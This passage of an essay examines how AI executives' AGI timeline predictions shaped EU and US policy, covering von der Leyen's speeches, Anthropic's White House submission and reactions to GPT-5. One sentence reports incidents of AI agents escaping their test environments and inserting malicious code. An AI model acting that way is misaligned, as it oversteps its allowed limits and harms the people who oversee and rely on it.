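Their criticism of the forecast itself looks weaker now than when they made it. They called the forecast "inaccurate" and, according to CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. There were data, such as the trend in task length that METR had already published, though people could reasonably disagree about what the data implied. The signatories also contrasted the executives' claims with "formal proof", which nobody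 can offer for any date, including 2050.

By December 2026, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could often complete programming tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. It was much worse at long, messy jobs, such as a month of office work. "Approach human reasoning" is a vague standard, but AI had met it on any ordinary reading, and had surpassed it in mathematics. A claim that AI would match people at most work in 2026 would be much harder to defend.

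The Commission's method is still not a good one. In 2024, an official who trusted the same kind of source could have repeated Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025.

The number of signatures is also weak evidence about the forecast. The signatories included psychologists, sociologists and ethicists as well as computer scientists, and people who disagree with an open letter don't sign it. A survey of researchers would have been better evidence for both sides.

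### Quoting the companies again

Von der Leyen cited company heads again in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, this time saying they were telling the Commission to go slower on AI that improves itself. She added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, complaining that the speech copied Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier" almost wholesale.

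This argument included no AGI date, but the link to policy is clearer than in 2025. Von der Leyen used the executives' view to support her argument and announced that the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them slow down (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*, 2026). She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other countries (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

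She cited both the executives and recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code. A meeting commits the EU to very little, though. Bram Vranken, a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, told Soares and Jahangir that she was praising guardrails while the Commission worked with the industry to loosen digital rules.

Shrishak and Birhane (2025), two critics of the 2025 speech, think company claims have already affected European spending. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, they point to the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission says the next generation of models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also quote Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who used one speech to say that machines now surpass people in intelligence and to endorse Huang.

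These examples show that officials use the industry's language, but the costs that Shrishak and Birhane list are harder to connect to it. They include the Commission's own chatbot project, at about €7 million over three years, and the nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud computing between 2020 and 2024. All of the cloud spending came before the speech, and much of it before ChatGPT. The EU also wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Officials might want this because they expect AGI soon, or only because they want to depend less on American cloud companies.

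### From an essay to the White House

Two months before von der Leyen's speech, Anthropic had given the US government a date for the arrival of Nobel-level "powerful AI". The White House science office was collecting recommendations for a national AI Action Plan, and Anthropic's submission drew on Amodei's essay about such AI.

In his essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a personal estimate of when powerful AI "could" arrive. The company's account of its recommendations to the government changed this to "we expect," and the submission itself stated without qualification that powerful AI would be built under the current administration. An official who read both the essay and the submission might count them as two sources, although Anthropic credited the date to the essay.

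Ryan Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research in autumn 2025 that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official AGI timeline. He gave it some credit for having one, since most companies leave outsiders to piece together a forecast from interviews.

There is no good evidence that the date changed American policy. To show this, a researcher would need drafts of the plan from before and after Anthropic's submission, or a measure that makes sense only if powerful AI arrives by about 2027. Overlap between the plan and Anthropic's requests wouldn't be enough, because a company may want the same policies whether AGI is two or twenty years away. Five months after the submission, the White House's best-known AI adviser publicly called AGI overhyped, so it evidently hadn't convinced him.

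### GPT-5 and the case for relaxing

That adviser was David Sacks, a technology investor and podcast host. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Two days later Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He argued that people worried about AI had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind, but the leading models performed at similar levels and kept overtaking one another.

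Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints Sacks's whole post. He referred only to "the latest releases", without naming GPT-5, and said things could change. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, was less careful. About a month after GPT-5's launch, he wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks used his argument to support competition among several American companies and a large role for open-source models. He thought the most likely bad outcome was an alliance of companies and the state that would censor people. Fortune (2025) placed him between Huang and Amodei, who were arguing publicly about where AI was heading.

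These policies predated GPT-5. When Donald Trump announced the AI Action Plan in July, he called for federal rules that would override state ones, according to former White House adviser Dean Ball. Sacks was still arguing against the "doomer" view the following January, when Fortune (2026) described the president's approach as deregulatory. Officials therefore more likely used GPT-5 as a new argument for an existing policy than changed their minds because of it.

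Critics have also looked for a connection with chip exports, but no public record shows one. In the same week, Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. An official who thinks AGI is far away has less reason to keep chips from a rival, so the deal is consistent with that view. However, the White House's technology staff reportedly didn't vet the deal, according to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*.

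Transformer warned that the launch of GPT-5 would make preparing for AGI seem less urgent, although the model was exactly on METR's trend. OpenAI had given a major version number to a model that wasn't much bigger than its predecessors, and people who expected a leap took the lack of one as a sign that progress was ending. There was also some real evidence for caution that week, as METR found that agents often wrote working code that needed tidying up before anyone could use it.

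Even a disappointing model should have changed a forecast only a little. Suppose an official gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and thought a modest release like GPT-5 was 60% likely if AGI was that close and 80% likely if it wasn't. The release should have lowered their estimate to about 16%. To lower it to 1%, which is closer to "proven wrong", such a release would have to be about 25 times as likely if AGI was further away than if it was that close.

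Krishnan's judgement looked weak within months, once programmers began to trust agents with whole projects. It looks weaker now that METR has estimated that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. By most definitions, AGI hadn't arrived by December 2026, so he would have been right if he had meant only that it wouldn't come within a year.

Sacks has been right so far that several companies would stay competitive, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had leading models in late 2026. But his inference from this was mistaken. Companies overtaking one another in 2025 showed that no runaway improvement had begun, but *AI 2027* had projected none for that year either.

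### Which links have evidence?

A policy can have several links to earlier claims, some much better documented than others. In the table, "cited" means that an official or company named the earlier claim as a source or reason. "Plausible" means that the timing or wording fits but there is no record of influence, and "unsupported" means there is little evidence beyond the claim having come first.

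| Claim or event | Possible effect | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements by Amodei, Altman and Huang | Von der Leyen's "next year" | Cited | The Commission named them when asked |
| Von der Leyen's "next year" | A more flexible EU budget | Plausible | She used it as an argument, but had several others |
| Company talk of AGI | The AI Continent plan | Plausible | The plan mentions AGI, but gives officials other reasons to invest |
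| Claims about AGI | The Commission's cloud contracts | Unsupported | The payments came before the speech |
| Amodei's essay | Anthropic's submission | Cited | Anthropic credited him with the date |
| Anthropic's submission | American AI policy | Unsupported | No known measure depended on the date |
| GPT-5's launch | Sacks's post | Plausible | He wrote about "the latest releases" two days later |
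| Doubts about imminent AGI | The chip export deal | Unsupported | The two only happened at about the same time |
| Executives' calls to slow down | The EU's planned meeting with AI companies | Cited | Von der Leyen gave their view as a reason |

The three cited links connect timeline claims only to statements or a meeting, not to a law or budget decision that officials would clearly have made differently without the claim.

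New models may influence officials more than executives' predictions about timelines do. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that releasing steadily better systems gives institutions time to adjust. Transformer makes a similar argument, saying the debate about regulation would have been vastly different without GPT-4, o1 and o3. Officials who have used a product have less need to rely on other people's claims about what it can do, but their reliance on direct experience also explains how one clumsy launch could mislead so many people.

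### Planning for more than one date

The Commission's defence, that governments should prepare for different scenarios, is a better policy than the one in the speech. Von der Leyen could have said that some company heads expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, that surveys of researchers pointed to the 2040s for a harder milestone, and that the budget had to work in either case. This would have been more accurate and would have strengthened her case for flexibility.

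Suppose a government can spend €1 billion on emergency plans that would prevent €20 billion of damage if AGI arrives within four years. The plans are worth the money if the chance of AGI in that time is above 5%. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, Metaculus's late 2026 date implies a chance of about 56%, and its January 2026 date implies 30%. The LEAP panel's experts, who give even odds of AGI by roughly 2057, imply about 9%. All three figures are above 5%, so the government should pay for the plans whichever forecast it believes.

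If a measure with the same benefit costs €8 billion, it is worthwhile only when the chance is above 40%. The decision then depends on which forecast the government uses, and if it had followed Metaculus, it would have changed its mind during 2026. Forecast dates matter most for expensive measures, such as a long halt to AI development, and least for cheap ones, such as testing models or planning for emergencies.

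Greenblatt's position shows how someone can reject a date and still want governments to act. He thought Anthropic's date was very unlikely, but he considered powerful AI plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. He also wrote that society was doing far too little to prepare for the risks.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development conclude that people should spend much less time on timelines, because a good policy shouldn't change with every new forecast. Others reply that forecasts first got many officials to take AI seriously. Both may be right, since a forecast can get an official's attention and still be a poor basis for policy.

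Governments can also use "different scenarios" as an excuse. A government that says it is ready for anything can never be wrong about what will happen, and it may not have prepared for anything in particular. To give the phrase meaning, it would have to publish the scenarios, their rough odds, and what it would do in each.

### When the date passes

Early dates attract attention but may later reduce trust in the speaker. If a forecaster publicises a year by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving, and that estimate is correct, there is still a 75% chance that the year will pass without AGI. Officials who remember only the year will then think the forecaster was wrong, and may take the next warning less seriously.

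Forecasters can lose credibility before the date they predicted has passed. Few had expected AGI in 2025, yet Krishnan treated one unimpressive model that August as a refutation of everyone who thought AGI was close. People who had predicted 2027 or 2030 lost credibility in Washington as if they had predicted 2025.

Officials who repeat a forecaster's date take a risk that the forecaster can avoid. Amodei can revise his estimate in his next interview, but an official's speech stays on the record, and a seven-year budget is hard to rewrite. The signatories of the 2025 letter thought that repeating company claims without checking them damaged Europe's reputation as a source of scientific knowledge. Von der Leyen will probably escape most of that damage, partly because AI has improved so much and partly because her claim used the word "approach", which makes it hard to disprove.

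Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that if Anthropic's forecast fails, it is very important for the people behind it to say so openly and change their views. Under his test, they would need to do so in July 2027, when the administration that received Anthropic's advice will have about a year and a half left in office.
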